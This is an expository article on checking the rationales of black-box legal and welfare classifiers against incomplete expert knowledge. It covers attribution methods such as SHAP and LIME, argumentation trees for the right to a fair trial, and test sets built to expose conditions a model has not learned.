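# Using incomplete domain knowledge to verify or repair explanations of black-box models

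## Right answers for the wrong reasons

A machine-learning model learns from past cases how to decide new ones. Many of these models are black boxes, meaning that their users either cannot see how they work inside or could not understand it if they looked. When such a model rejects a claim, the claimant may want to know why, and so may the official who has to sign the letter. An explanation is an account of what the decision depended on, and it can come from the model itself or from a separate tool. Experts can check the explanation against their domain knowledge, which is whatever they can state about which conditions justify which decisions. That knowledge is nearly always incomplete. Researchers have been studying how far experts can still use it to detect models that decide for bad reasons and explanations that misdescribe good models.

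A small invented welfare benefit shows the difficulty well, and researchers have gone on using it for some thirty years. Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, devised it to find out whether neural networks could decide legal cases, and whether anyone could then defend their reasons. (A neural network consists of layers of simple connected units; training adjusts the strength of the connections until the outputs match the known answers.) He made up the law because with a real and poorly understood one nobody could say whether the network's reasons were the right ones. The benefit helps pensioners with the cost of visiting a husband or wife in hospital. A claimant must meet six conditions:

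1. The claimant has reached pensionable age, which is 60 for women and 65 for men.
2. The claimant paid contributions in at least four of the last five relevant years.
3. The claimant is married to the patient.
4. The claimant is not absent from the UK.
5. The claimant has no more than £3,000 in capital.
6. The claimant lives within 50 miles of the hospital if the patient is an in-patient, or at least 50 miles away if the patient is an out-patient.

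Failing any one of these sinks the claim, so the rule is a conjunction, with ∧ standing for "and":

$$\text{Eligible} \iff C_1 \land C_2 \land C_3 \land C_4 \land C_5 \land C_6$$

Some of the six are themselves compound. Steging, Renooij and colleagues (2023), in *Arguments, rules and cases in law*, who published a program that generates claims under the benefit, write out the first and the last like this, with ∨ for "or":

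$$C_1 \iff (\text{female} \land \text{age} \ge 60) \lor (\text{male} \land \text{age} \ge 65)$$

$$C_6 \iff (\text{in-patient} \land \text{distance} < 50) \lor (\text{out-patient} \land \text{distance} \ge 50)$$

Both are hard to learn from examples, because sex matters only for people aged 60 to 64, and a long journey counts for or against the claim depending on the type of patient. Twelve facts about the claimant determine the outcome, but Bench-Capon added 52 irrelevant ones to each record to test whether they would hurt performance.

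A model that applies five of the conditions perfectly but never uses age can still score very well. Suppose it is tested on 2,400 claims generated by Bench-Capon's recipe. Half are good. The other 1,200 come in six groups of 200, each built to fail one chosen condition, with random values in the rest of the record. The model correctly classifies the 1,200 good claims and the 1,000 bad ones built to fail a condition it applies. It wrongly accepts a claim from the remaining group, built to fail on age, only if that claim meets the other five conditions. Bench-Capon estimated that a random record fails any given condition about half the time, so the probability of this is $1/2^5$, or 1 in 32. The model therefore makes about six errors, for an accuracy of 99.7%, even though it would pay a pensioner's benefit to a child who met the other five conditions. If anything, six is an overestimate, because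 five random yes-or-no contribution entries contain four or more yeses only 6 times in 32.

Dropping a second condition lowers accuracy only slightly more. Bench-Capon calculated in the same way that a model with four conditions would score 98.95%. The networks he trained scored about 99% and had missed two conditions.

The score depends heavily on which claims are used to test the model. If each bad claim fails exactly one condition, the same model accepts all 200 people who are too young, making roughly thirty times as many errors as before. Real claims may resemble this set. Bench-Capon thought that people mostly apply when they have some chance of qualifying, which would make near misses common, but he noted that this assumes claimants understand the rules.

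### Two faults that look alike

A model's *rationale* is the set of conditions on which its decisions actually depend. The model that never uses age has an *incomplete rationale* because it ignores a condition on which the decision should depend. A model has a *wrong rationale* if it relies on something that does not justify the decision. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes one such model, a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages about atheism from messages about Christianity. It classified 94% of unseen messages correctly, partly by relying on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

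The legal literature calls a model's rationale "unsound" both when it misses relevant conditions and when it relies on irrelevant facts. *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2021), for example, uses "not sound" for the rationale of networks that missed two conditions of the benefit. The two faults are worth distinguishing because the first is repaired by making the model use the missing conditions, and the second by making it stop using the irrelevant facts.

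Neither fault can be detected from accuracy alone. Bench-Capon concluded that one can judge a rationale only against independent knowledge of the domain. This is awkward for users, because much of the appeal of a learned model is that nobody has to work out the rules, yet someone must know at least some of them to check its reasons. Accuracy might be enough in character recognition, but Bench-Capon argues that a legal decision needs a justification as well as a correct result. Steging, in the seminar slides *Responsible AI*, cites the Dutch childcare benefit scandal, in which 26,000 parents were wrongly accused, as a case where a risk-assessment system had both its predictions and its reasons wrong.

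An explanation can be wrong independently of the model. A *faithful explanation* describes the model's rationale correctly, whether or not that rationale is good. For example, a faithful explanation of the newsgroup classifier includes the word "Posting". A rationale can be good or bad and its explanation faithful or unfaithful, which gives four situations, illustrated here with the age condition.

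| | Explanation is faithful | Explanation is unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| **Rationale is good** | The model applies all six conditions and the explanation includes all six. Leave both alone. | The model applies all six, but the explanation omits age. Correct the explanation and leave the model alone. |
| **Rationale is bad** | The model ignores age, and the explanation omits age. Correct the model and keep the explanation method. | The model ignores age, but the explanation includes it. Test the model directly, then correct both. |

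An official who reads the explanation sees only part of this. If the explanation omits age, the model may ignore age, or the explanation tool may have dropped it. Retraining a model that applied the age rule all along wastes effort and may make it worse. If the model does ignore age, replacing the explanation tool leaves forty-year-olds collecting the benefit. An explanation that includes all six conditions is no more decisive, because the model may be good or the explanation may make a bad model look good. Steging warns that explanation tools can wrongly suggest that a rationale is sound.

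A worse mistake is to change an explanation that was already faithful. Suppose the model ignores age, the explanation correctly omits it, and someone adds age to the explanation because the experts expect to see it there. The model is as bad as before, but readers of the explanation can no longer tell. To know whether to repair the model or the explanation, the official needs evidence about the model's behaviour that does not come from the explanation. For instance, she could submit the same claim twice with only the age changed.

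Faithfulness comes in degrees, which the table simplifies. As Ribeiro and colleagues point out, an explanation can usually be completely faithful only if it is the complete description of the model, which nobody could follow in the first place.

### How SHAP and LIME score features

Most of the explanations experts see for models of this kind are *attributions*, which give each input feature a score for its influence on the output. For one successful claimant, being married to the patient and having low capital might get positive scores, and distance a small negative one. These scores are coarser than a rationale. From a high score for age, the official can tell that age mattered to the decision but not what the cut-off was, because a model that pays people from age 45 and one that pays them from 60 can both produce that score.

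SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, adapts a rule from game theory for sharing out a team's winnings among its players. The calculation starts from the model's average output, with nothing yet known about the case, and brings in the features one at a time. Each feature gets the credit for the change in the expected output when its value arrives. The credit depends on the order of arrival, so SHAP averages over every possible order. The score of feature $i$ is

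$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where $F$ is the set of all features, $v(S)$ is the expected output given only the features in $S$, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. Take a cut-down benefit with two conditions, marriage to the patient and presence in the UK, each true of half of all claimants independently. The average output is 1/4. For a claimant who meets both, bringing in marriage first raises the expected output from 1/4 to 1/2, and presence then raises it from 1/2 to 1. In the other order the credits swap. Each feature therefore scores 3/8, and 1/4 + 3/8 + 3/8 comes to 1, which is the model's output. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one set of additive scores adds up in this way while also giving nothing to absent features and never lowering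 a feature's score when its contribution rises or stays the same. With dozens of features there are far too many subsets to go through, so practical versions take samples, and they commonly treat the features as independent of one another. On real claims that can mean running the model on a ten-year-old with a full contribution record.

LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, experiments in the neighbourhood of a single case. It makes many altered copies of the case by removing parts of it at random, runs the model on each copy, and gives a copy more weight the closer it stays to the original. It then fits a very simple model, a weighted sum of a few features, to the results by making the following as small as it can:

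$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2$$

Here $f(z)$ is the black box's output on an altered copy, $g(z')$ is the output of the simple sum, and $\pi_x(z)$ is the copy's closeness to the original case $x$. A cap on the number of features keeps the result readable, and the fitted weights are the scores. Ribeiro and colleagues say only that such an explanation is *locally faithful*, meaning that it matches the model near $x$. They concede that if the model is strongly non-linear even there, no faithful explanation of this form may exist, though LIME can estimate how well its sum fits the samples. The hospital condition could cause this problem, because distance counts against the claim for in-patients and in its favour for out-patients. A single weight fitted to an even mixture of the two is near zero, although the model uses distance every time.

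### What the experts may not know

The official in these examples knows all six conditions. Real experts may not know a condition, may know it only roughly, or may have it wrong, and each of these problems misleads them in a different way.

Suppose first that the official has never heard of the contributions rule. A model that ignores contributions looks fine to her, and its accuracy may not reveal the omission. Steging and colleagues, describing earlier work on the benefit, mention a program that learned highly accurate rules from the data, none of which concerned contributions. A model that applies the rule, with a faithful explanation, seems to her to rely on something irrelevant, and she may ask for a repair that makes it worse.

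Coarse knowledge lets more errors through. An official who knows that the benefit is for "pensioners", but not the qualifying ages, can object to a model that pays people of thirty but not to one that pays women at 58. How much information is lost depends on where the boundaries between groups fall. One group of researchers sorted the claimants' ages into under 60, 60 to 64 and over 64, which kept everything the rule needs because they knew enough to put the boundaries in the right places. With an arbitrary boundary at 50, women of 55 and women of 62 would have been in the same group, and no rule about groups could have separated them.

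Mistaken knowledge does the most damage, because the expert has no reason to withhold judgement. Someone who believes that the hospital limit is 40 miles will mark correct decisions as errors and correct the model towards her own mistake. Even careful people introduce small errors like this when they write a rule down. Bench-Capon's wording lets a claimant have exactly £3,000, while the formula that Steging and colleagues give for the same condition requires less than £3,000. The difference hardly matters on random data, but an expert who used the formula to test claimants with exactly £3,000 would find fault with a model that followed the wording.

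Incomplete knowledge is easy to confuse with incomplete data. In *Improving Rationales with Small, Inconsistent and Incomplete Data*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij studied problems with the data. They had a full set of rules, drawn up with legal experts, for when a court should find a violation of the right to a fair trial, and they used it to generate artificial cases with 32 yes-or-no facts each. In separate experiments, they blanked out some of the facts in the training cases, flipped some, or supplied as few as ten cases. They could still check each network against the intact rules. An expert with incomplete knowledge may have perfect case files but no full set of rules to check against. A claimant can fill in a blank capital box on a claim form, but an official who does not know that there is a capital limit may not discover it from another thousand completed forms, because on claims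 like Bench-Capon's a missing condition produces about six errors in 2,400.

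## Writing down what the experts know and what it can settle

The official who has never heard of the contributions rule can still check the model against other things she knows about the benefit. How much she can check depends on the form of her knowledge. The table lists six forms, roughly from strongest to weakest.

| What the expert can state | Example | Check it permits |
|---|---|---|
| A full rule | The six conditions of the hospital benefit | Work out the correct answer to any claim, and compare the model's answer and reasons with it. |
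| One necessary condition | Nobody with more than £3,000 qualifies. | Look for awards to people with more than £3,000. Each one is an error, whatever the other facts. |
| The direction of an effect | More capital never helps a claim. | Raise the capital and change nothing else. A refusal must not turn into an award. |
| The irrelevance of a feature | Hair colour does not matter. | Change only the hair colour. The decision must stay the same. |
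| A preference between factors | A company's efforts to guard a secret outweigh the ease of copying it. | Find cases where only these two factors conflict. The model should side with the efforts to guard the secret. |
| A list of relevant concepts | Age, contributions and capital matter. | Look for explanations that mention none of these, or that mention something else, and ask why. |

The preference comes from US trade secrets law because nothing can make up for a failed condition in the hospital benefit. Collenette, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2023), in *Explainable AI Tools for Legal Reasoning about Cases*, find it in *Mason v. Jack Daniel Distillery*, a 1987 decision in which an Alabama appeals court noted that courts had protected secrets even when competitors could easily duplicate them. Trade secrets law also has a good list of relevant concepts. The Restatement of Torts, a summary of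 US common law, lists six factors for deciding whether information is a trade secret, such as its value and the money spent developing it, but gives them no weights. It calls them "some factors", so a model that relies on a seventh may still be right.

Knowing the direction of an effect is more useful when combined with decided cases. In another trade secrets case, *Technicon*, someone had spent over 2,000 hours trying to reproduce the information without getting a fully working product. The court held that the secret was not "readily ascertainable". More hours can only strengthen that conclusion, so a secret that takes 3,000 hours to reproduce is not readily ascertainable either. The decision does not establish whether a secret that takes 200 hours is readily ascertainable. For some features, such as distance from the hospital, the effect has no single direction.

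Experts may also know background constraints, meaning facts about which combinations of values can occur. For example, no ten-year-old has a full contribution record. These constraints help separate realistic claims from impossible ones, but they do not determine who should get the benefit.

### Confirmed, refuted or undecided

We can work out exactly what incomplete knowledge settles by treating it as the set of all complete theories compatible with it. An explanation gives reasons for an outcome, and it is right under a theory if the theory implies that those reasons are enough for that outcome. The expert can *confirm* an explanation if it is right under every theory in the set, and *refute* it if it is wrong under every one. If it is right under some theories and wrong under others, she has to leave it *undecided*.

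Suppose the official knows that the claimant must be married to the patient ($C_3$), must not be absent from the UK ($C_4$) and must have no more than £3,000 ($C_5$). She does not know whether age ($C_1$), contributions ($C_2$) or distance ($C_6$) matter. To keep the numbers small, assume that each of these three conditions either applies exactly as in the real rule or does not apply at all. That leaves $2^3 = 8$ theories, all of the form

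$$\text{Eligible} \iff C_3 \land C_4 \land C_5 \land (\text{some, all or none of } C_1, C_2, C_6)$$

| Explanation | Right under | Verdict | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused because the claimant has £8,000 in capital | 8 of 8 | Confirmed | Every theory includes the £3,000 limit. |
| Awarded because the claimant is married to the patient and is in the UK | 0 of 8 | Refuted | Every theory also requires low capital, so these two reasons are never enough. |
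| Refused because the claimant paid contributions in only two of the last five years | 4 of 8 | Undecided | Half the theories include the contributions condition. |

If a colleague tells her that contributions do count, she can rule out the four theories without that condition and confirm the last explanation too. The other two verdicts do not change, because a statement that holds in all eight theories also holds in any four of them. The verdicts are reliable only if her knowledge is correct. If she believes that the capital limit is £2,000, the real rule is not among her theories, and she will confirm the refusal of a claimant with £2,500.

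An official who knows some necessary conditions can check refusals much more easily than awards. One failed condition justifies a refusal, but an award requires the claimant to meet every condition, including any the official doesn't know about. "Awarded because the claimant is married to the patient, is in the UK and has £500" is right under only one of her eight theories, the one with no further conditions. That doesn't make it 1/8 likely to be right, because the theories may not be equally probable. She could confirm an award only if she knew that her list of conditions was complete. A model that ignores a necessary condition therefore makes its mistakes in the decisions she is less able to check.

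All three verdicts are about the reasons in the explanation. A confirmed explanation can still be unfaithful, for example if the model refused the claimant with £8,000 because of her postcode.

### How experts wrote down the right to a fair trial

Turning a real area of law into something this explicit takes a lot of work. One of the most developed examples covers Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which guarantees a fair trial. Collenette and colleagues arranged the law as a tree with the verdict at the top. The verdict depends on five issues:

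1. The applicant is a victim.
2. The application is admissible.
3. The case was fair and public.
4. The applicant was presumed innocent.
5. The applicant had the minimum rights of defence.

Most of the issues break down into abstract factors, such as the independence of the court. The lowest level consists of base factors, which are yes-or-no questions about the case. Steging and colleagues used a version with 5 issues, 14 abstract factors and 32 base factors. The table that Collenette and colleagues published also has 5 issues, but it has 12 abstract factors and 35 base factors.

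Every factor above the bottom level has an exact condition. For example, the case can be fair only if the national courts upheld legal certainty, $L$, which the tree defines as

$$L \iff (B \lor N) \land \neg(D \land \neg T)$$

$B$ means that the highest court's findings are binding, and $N$ means that a court reopened the case because of new facts or a fundamental defect. $D$ means that the case law has deep and long-standing differences, and $T$ means that the courts have used some tool to overcome them. So these differences count against the state only if the courts have not used such a tool.

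*ANGELIC II* (Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2023) sets out in full the ANGELIC method for drawing up such trees. The analysts draw on whatever sources are available, including statutes, commentaries, leading cases and experts. In projects with law firms, the firms' checklists and staff manuals proved particularly useful, and for Article 6 the analysts relied on the Court's guides for lawyers. The analysts then split the question to be decided into issues, and the issues into factors, until they reach questions that a user can answer. For each factor they list conditions for accepting or rejecting it, in order of priority, and a program stops at the first one that applies. They also record which statute or case each condition came from, so that if a court overturns a precedent, someone can find the parts of the tree that depended on it.

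The last entry in each list is a default, which applies when no other entry does. Defaults make sense in court, where a party with the burden of proof loses any point it cannot prove. They are less suitable for checking explanations, because the tree never returns "undecided". If nobody has recorded that the applicant could see a lawyer, the published code reports that he was prevented from seeing one. Anyone using the tree as incomplete knowledge would have to try both answers to every open question and see whether the verdict changes.

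The Court's guides also left gaps that only a specialist could fill. One question in the original tree was whether the applicant, the person bringing the case, was the victim, which is hard to answer without knowing what the Court means by a victim. Atkinson, Collenette and colleagues (2021), in *From Formal Models to Practical Tools*, brought in an expert on the Convention to break such questions down. For admissibility alone, they went from 5 factors and 7 questions to 26 factors and 61 questions. One new question is whether the applicant is a *potential* victim. The Court accepts some potential victims because of decisions like *Soering v. the United Kingdom* (1989), which concerned extradition to a country where the applicant's rights might be at risk. Someone who had read only the Convention might well reject a correct explanation that relied on the applicant being a potential victim.

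Collenette and colleagues ran their full Article 6 program on 40 past cases (one is counted twice because it appears in both batches), and it agreed with the Court on 39. They traced the single error to a factor that someone had entered wrongly for the case, not to the logic of the tree. The factor's wording may have contributed, because the question asks whether the government caused unreasonable delays, but the program treats the factor as meaning that it did not.

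This is good evidence that the tree combines the factors correctly. It is weaker evidence that the tree contains the law, because the tree has a full rule for combining the answers but only rough knowledge of how to reach them. The base factors include questions like "Was there equality of arms?", and answering those is a large part of what the judges do. The researchers also took their answers from the published judgments, which the judges had written to justify decisions already made. Collenette and colleagues raise this objection against machine-learning systems that use the same texts.

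Copying knowledge from one project to another can also introduce errors. Steging and colleagues generate cases from the tree to test neural networks, and they label a case a violation when all five issues hold. In the published tree, that combination means there was *no* violation. A network can learn the pattern under either label, but anyone who took the conditions from one source and the labels from the other would get the verdicts backwards.

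### Letting a program propose the knowledge

Building a tree like this takes a lot of expert time. Santosh, Ashley and colleagues (2024) reviewed decades of such systems in *Towards Supporting Legal Argumentation with NLP*. They concluded that the systems model legal reasoning faithfully but need expensive expertise, and they think large language models can help with this problem. In *Justifying Black-Box Predictions with Domain Knowledge*, Peters, Bex and Prakken (2025) try to save expert time with an older kind of program that learns rules from data and uses them to propose preferences between factors. Experts can then debate or change those preferences.

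Their example is a black box that predicts whether a violent incident was an act of terrorism. To justify a prediction, their method looks for a precedent, a past case with the same outcome and as few relevant differences as possible. If every difference strengthens the case for that outcome, the precedent is enough to justify the prediction, just as the outcome at 2,000 hours was enough to settle the outcome at 3,000. Otherwise the method constructs an argument between a proponent of the prediction and an opponent.

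Suppose the precedent is a terrorist attack with 5 casualties and a simple weapon, and the new incident has 10 casualties and a sophisticated weapon. Suppose also that sophisticated weapons are more typical of other incidents, such as targeted assassinations. The opponent therefore objects that the weapon weakens the case for classifying the new incident as terrorism. The proponent replies that the higher casualties compensate for the untypical weapon. This reply depends on the domain knowledge that casualties matter more than the weapon.

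Experts can attach conditions to such a preference. In the example it applies only if there are at least 4 casualties. An exception cancels it if the weapon is extremely sophisticated, and a further exception restores it if there are at least 30 casualties. With 10 casualties and a highly sophisticated weapon, the proponent's reply stands. If the weapon is extremely sophisticated it fails, but with 35 casualties it stands again. Experts can also combine factors, for instance by requiring

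$$0.3 \times \text{casualties} + 0.7 \times \text{public fear} \ge 10$$

so that an attack with few casualties can still qualify if it causes enough fear. Such statements are easy to get wrong. In several places the paper's own notation for the casualties example ranks the weapon above the casualties, the reverse of what the text says.

The proponent can always win this argument, because when no real compensation is available the method allows an empty one, which amounts to asserting that the differences do not matter. Peters and colleagues included it so that every prediction would have a justification, and they call it "somewhat unsatisfactory but necessary". Since every prediction has a justification, having one is not evidence that the prediction is right. An expert learns more by checking whether the compensation is empty and, if it is not, whether she agrees with the preference behind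 it. Even if she agrees, she learns only that the outcome is defensible, because the argument does not describe how the black box reached it.

To find preferences automatically, Peters and colleagues first run RIPPER, a program that learns short if-then rules from the data. Each rule picks out a group of cases. Within that group they add up the squared SHAP scores of different sets of features and average them over the cases. They prefer set $A$ to set $B$ if its total, $\bar\phi_A$, is sufficiently larger:

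$$\frac{\bar\phi_A - \bar\phi_B}{\bar\phi_B} > \delta$$

where $\delta$ is a threshold that the user chooses. They also reject preferences whose favoured set contains strongly correlated features, since adding up their scores can count the same influence twice. RIPPER finds only simple conditions, so it would not discover the weighted sum of casualties and fear.

They tried this on incidents after 1997 in the Global Terrorism Database. The task was to predict whether an attack was a suicide attack, using facts likely to be available soon afterwards. The black box reached 98% accuracy, but suicide attacks are a small minority, so its F1 score of 0.80, which accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms, is a better measure of how well it worked. RIPPER produced 56 rules that appeared in more than one of five training runs. One of them predicts a suicide attack for bombings in 2013 and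 2014 with fewer than two perpetrators. One preference the method produced ranks the number of terrorists killed and the year (combined importance 5.85) above the number of people wounded and the size of any ransom (0.34). The relative difference is about 16, far above 5, the highest threshold they tried.

An expert would probably doubt this preference. Suicide attackers usually die, so the number of terrorists killed nearly reveals whether an attack was a suicide attack, and the year is hardly a reason for anything. But no experts took part in the evaluation, which counted the preferences and measured how many features each contained without testing whether any of them were true. The 56 rules allowed up to 115,192 different preferences. Peters and colleagues think experts could realistically inspect the rules and the strongest preferences, but not the whole list. Nobody has yet shown that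 experts who start from such a list end up with better knowledge than experts who start without one.

A more serious problem is that the proposed knowledge can repeat the model's errors. Suppose someone applies the method to the benefit model that ignores age. Age gets a SHAP score of about zero, so every feature the model uses outranks it. The model awards the benefit to a twelve-year-old with £100, and the method cites a pensioner with £2,900 as the precedent. The opponent objects that the child is too young. The proponent replies that the child's lower capital compensates, because capital matters more than age. That ranking appears to be domain knowledge, but it came from the faulty model.

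Peters and colleagues take the scores from the black box to keep the justification close to the model. That is reasonable for describing what the model does, but it makes the preferences useless for checking whether the model is right. Taking them from a separate program trained on the same data would help only partly, because different programs can miss the same things. For example, Steging and colleagues report that a rule-mining program had trouble with the hospital-distance condition, which Bench-Capon's neural networks had also failed to learn properly.

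Experts can strike out a bad preference when they see it, but they may never see a feature that the model ignores, because Peters and colleagues compare only the eight most important features to limit the computation. Experts therefore need to write down the conditions they know before looking at the program's proposals. Even a little outside knowledge can make a large difference. In an experiment on the hospital benefit that Steging and colleagues describe, an expert explained to a rule-learning program why it had misclassified six claims. The program then produced a very accurate set of rules, whose only flaw was a slightly wrong distance limit.

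## Testing and retraining the model with cases built from expert knowledge

Once an expert has written down a condition, she can find out whether a model applies it without looking at any explanation. She builds cases whose outcome depends on that condition alone and counts how many the model gets right. Steging and colleagues turned this idea into a four-step method called Tailored Rationale Evaluation and Improvement:

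1. Measure the model's performance in the usual way, and continue only if it is good enough.
2. Build a *rationale test set* for each condition of interest, made of cases that a model can answer correctly only if it has learned that condition.
3. Run the model on these sets.
4. If it does badly on any of them, retrain it on a *tailored training set*, which is training data rebuilt to teach the missing condition.

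They compare the test sets to unit tests in software, where programmers check one component of a program at a time on inputs with known answers. When the rule is a conjunction, like the hospital benefit, the sets are simple to build. To test condition $C_k$, the expert makes all the other conditions true and lets the facts behind $C_k$ vary. Among those claims,

$$\text{Eligible} \iff C_k$$

so a model that ignores $C_k$ will accept everyone. The expert needs only the model's answers, so the method works on any kind of black box.

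### What the networks had missed

Bench-Capon did something very similar in 1993. His three networks had one, two and three hidden layers (layers of units between the input and the output), and they classified between 98.75% and 99.25% of 2,000 ordinary test claims correctly. He then took claims that met every condition except possibly the one about age, and varied the age from 0 to 100 for both sexes. The networks with one and two hidden layers accepted nearly everyone, including small children. The network with three hidden layers used age and sex, but it accepted people far too young and set the qualifying ages for men and women 15 years apart instead of five. It was also the least accurate of the three on the ordinary claims, so choosing a network by accuracy would have ruled out the only one that used age. None of the three used the distance condition.

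He also tested them on claims where each bad claim failed exactly one condition, and accuracy fell to between 72% and 77%. A model that applied four of the six conditions perfectly and ignored the other two would score 83.3%, because it would get all the good claims right and two thirds of the bad ones. The networks must therefore have applied some of those four conditions badly, as well as missing the other two.

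In a 2021 bachelor's thesis that Steging supervised, Bram Rijsbosch confirmed this by building a separate test set for each of the six conditions. His networks scored over 98% on ordinary claims but below 89% on each of the six sets. They scored only 84% to 88% even on the set for marriage to the patient, which is a single yes-or-no fact.

A network can be right 98% of the time without having properly learned any condition, because the bad claims in the ordinary data fail about four conditions each, on average. A network that adds up warning signs and rejects a claim only when there are several would classify nearly all of these claims correctly, but would still accept many people who fail just one condition. Rijsbosch suspected that his networks had learned a pattern of this kind instead of the conditions, but did not identify it.

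In 2021 Steging and colleagues repeated the original experiment with modern software. They ran the whole procedure 50 times, from generating the data to testing the networks, and also tried a much larger training set. These are the average accuracies, in percent, of their networks with one hidden layer. In the "single-failure" data, every bad claim fails exactly one condition.

| Training data | Ordinary claims | Single-failure claims | Age test set | Distance test set |
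|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 ordinary claims | 98.97 | 72.39 | 52.14 | 50.05 |
| 2,400 single-failure claims | 96.13 | 90.51 | 86.40 | 85.77 |
| 50,000 ordinary claims | 99.80 | 80.98 | 60.22 | 64.44 |
| 50,000 single-failure claims | 99.64 | 98.53 | 98.51 | 97.17 |

Half the claims in the distance set are good, so a network that ignores distance and accepts everybody scores 50%. On the age set, accepting everybody would score 42.5%, and refusing only children of ten and under would score about the 52% shown in the first row.

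Only about six of the 2,400 ordinary claims fail on age alone, so a network that ignores age loses very little accuracy, which explains the result in the first row. The single-failure set contains 200 such claims. Bench-Capon estimates that 50,000 ordinary claims contain about 130, which is why more data helped a little.

Another result supports this explanation. Steging and colleagues reduced the benefit's eligibility rules to the age and distance conditions, removed the irrelevant facts, and trained networks on 50,000 ordinary claims. The networks scored at least 97% on the test sets for both conditions. They could therefore learn these conditions, but the full set of ordinary claims hardly required it.

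The usual technical remedies helped less. Rijsbosch found that larger networks reached at most about 80% on single-failure claims. Removing all 52 irrelevant facts raised this to about 85%, and adding many more ordinary claims raised it to about 90%.

To check that the result was not peculiar to Bench-Capon's invented law, he also wrote a second set of six conditions. These were based on the Dutch childcare benefit, simplified in places, with 15 relevant and 85 irrelevant facts. He trained on 28,000 cases because the tax authority's risk model had used about 30,000 for training and testing. His best network scored 98.57% on ordinary cases. It learned the two simplest conditions almost perfectly, but scored only 63% on the condition about nationality and residence permits, and 69% on the one about hours of childcare and the hourly rate.

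### What retraining gains and costs

Single-failure claims can also serve as a tailored training set. When Bench-Capon retrained his networks on them, the two smaller ones did as well as before on ordinary claims and reached 98% accuracy on single-failure claims. The networks still got the age condition wrong. They accepted women from about 45 and men from about 50, although the five-year gap between them was now correct. They also accepted out-patients' spouses from about 40 miles away instead of 50.

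The replication found a larger improvement in how well the networks applied the conditions, but only with more data. After training on 50,000 single-failure claims, the networks correctly switched from refusal to award at 60 for women and 65 for men. Training on 2,400 claims also helped, but the networks were much less precise and made more mistakes on ordinary claims, where accuracy fell from 98.97% to 96.13%, nearly quadrupling the number of errors.

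Whether that is a good trade depends on who applies. If incoming claims are a mixture of the two kinds of test data, the figures in the table imply that the retrained network makes fewer errors overall when more than about one claim in seven is of the single-failure kind. If Bench-Capon was right that most people apply only when they have some chance of qualifying, retraining is well worth it. An agency could estimate the proportion by counting how many in a sample of refused claims failed on a single condition, although it would have to know all the conditions. With 50,000 training claims the choice is easier, because the tailored set lowers accuracy on ordinary claims by only 0.16 percentage points.

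Retraining can also fail or make a network worse. Bench-Capon's network with three hidden layers never got much above 80% on the single-failure claims. On the childcare benefit, retraining raised the nationality score of Rijsbosch's smallest network from 63% to 91% and lowered its score on ordinary cases by half a point. But it lowered his largest network's score on ordinary cases from 93% to 63.5%. A likely reason is that ordinary data contain many easy refusals from which a network can start learning, while every refusal in single-failure data depends on one detail. Anyone who carries out the fourth step should therefore repeat the first three.

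### Dutch tort law and a figure that does not add up

The hospital benefit has no exceptions, and its conditions are independent of one another. Dutch tort law, the law on compensating people for damage, is less tidy. Steging and colleagues encoded two articles of the Dutch civil code that say when someone must repair damage. The person's act must have caused damage, it must have been unlawful, and it must be imputable to that person, meaning roughly that they are answerable for it. If the act broke a statutory duty, the purpose of that duty must also have been to prevent damage of this sort. The whole scheme uses ten yes-or-no facts. The two most interesting conditions are

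$$\text{Imputable} \iff F \lor L \lor O$$

$$\text{Unlawful} \iff N \lor (S \land \neg J) \lor (R \land \neg J)$$

An act is imputable if it results from the person's fault ($F$), or from something for which the law ($L$) or common opinion ($O$) holds them responsible. It is unlawful if it breaks an unwritten norm of proper conduct ($N$), or if, without a ground of justification ($J$), it breaks a statutory duty ($S$) or infringes a right ($R$). Steging and colleagues swap the names of the two conditions in their formulas, but the definitions here fit both the text of the civil code and the sizes of their test sets.

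The statutory duty $S$ makes the test sets harder to build because it appears in two conditions. A tester who sets $S$ to true to make an act unlawful may also violate the condition about the duty's purpose. There would then be no duty to repair, but for a reason the test was not meant to cover. Steging and colleagues avoided this by using only cases that satisfy the purpose condition.

Ten yes-or-no facts allow $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ different cases, and 112 of these involve a duty to repair. Networks trained on 5,000 cases learned the law almost perfectly, but with only 1,024 possible cases, a lookup table would have done as well. The more realistic test used training sets of 500 cases, which covered about 35% of the possible cases. Average accuracy on the general test set over 50 runs was still 98% to 99%.

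The test set for imputability has 128 cases. An act fails this condition only if $F$, $L$ and $O$ are all false, which happens in one of their eight combinations, so 112 of the cases are imputable and 16 are not. A network that treats every act as imputable therefore scores 87.5% on this set. The networks trained on 500 cases did not do much better, scoring between 91% and 94%.

How much the networks had learned is unclear, because two of the published figures conflict. Steging and colleagues report that the networks with three hidden layers wrongly judged 87.5% of the 16 non-imputable acts to be imputable and made no errors on the imputable ones. That would be 14 errors in 128 cases, an accuracy of 89.06%. But they also report an average accuracy of 91.45% for the same networks on the same set, which means about 11 errors, or about 68% of the non-imputable acts.

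The figures for unlawfulness also conflict, but in the opposite direction. That test set has 168 cases, of which 56 are lawful. The reported accuracy of 92.96% implies that the networks misjudged about 21% of the lawful acts, whereas the reported error rate is 1.8%. The published error rates come from the networks' average outputs, which lie between 0 and 1, but this does not explain the conflict. If a network counts an output above 0.5 as a yes and misjudges 68% of the non-imputable acts, its average output on them cannot exceed 0.84, which is too low to match the reported error rate of 87.5%. The error rates more likely describe a single network, because 87.5% is exactly 14 out of 16 and 1.8% is 1 out of 56.

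The 68% is the safer figure because it follows from accuracies reported with their spread over 50 runs. It still means that the networks misjudged most of the non-imputable acts while scoring 98% in general. The cause is probably the same as with age in the hospital benefit. Of the 912 possible cases without a duty to repair, only 16 fail on imputability alone. A training set of 500 has 250 cases without a duty, of which about four fail on imputability alone and about 15 on unlawfulness alone. The larger number for unlawfulness fits the lower error rate on that condition.

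### Imperfect data about the right to a fair trial

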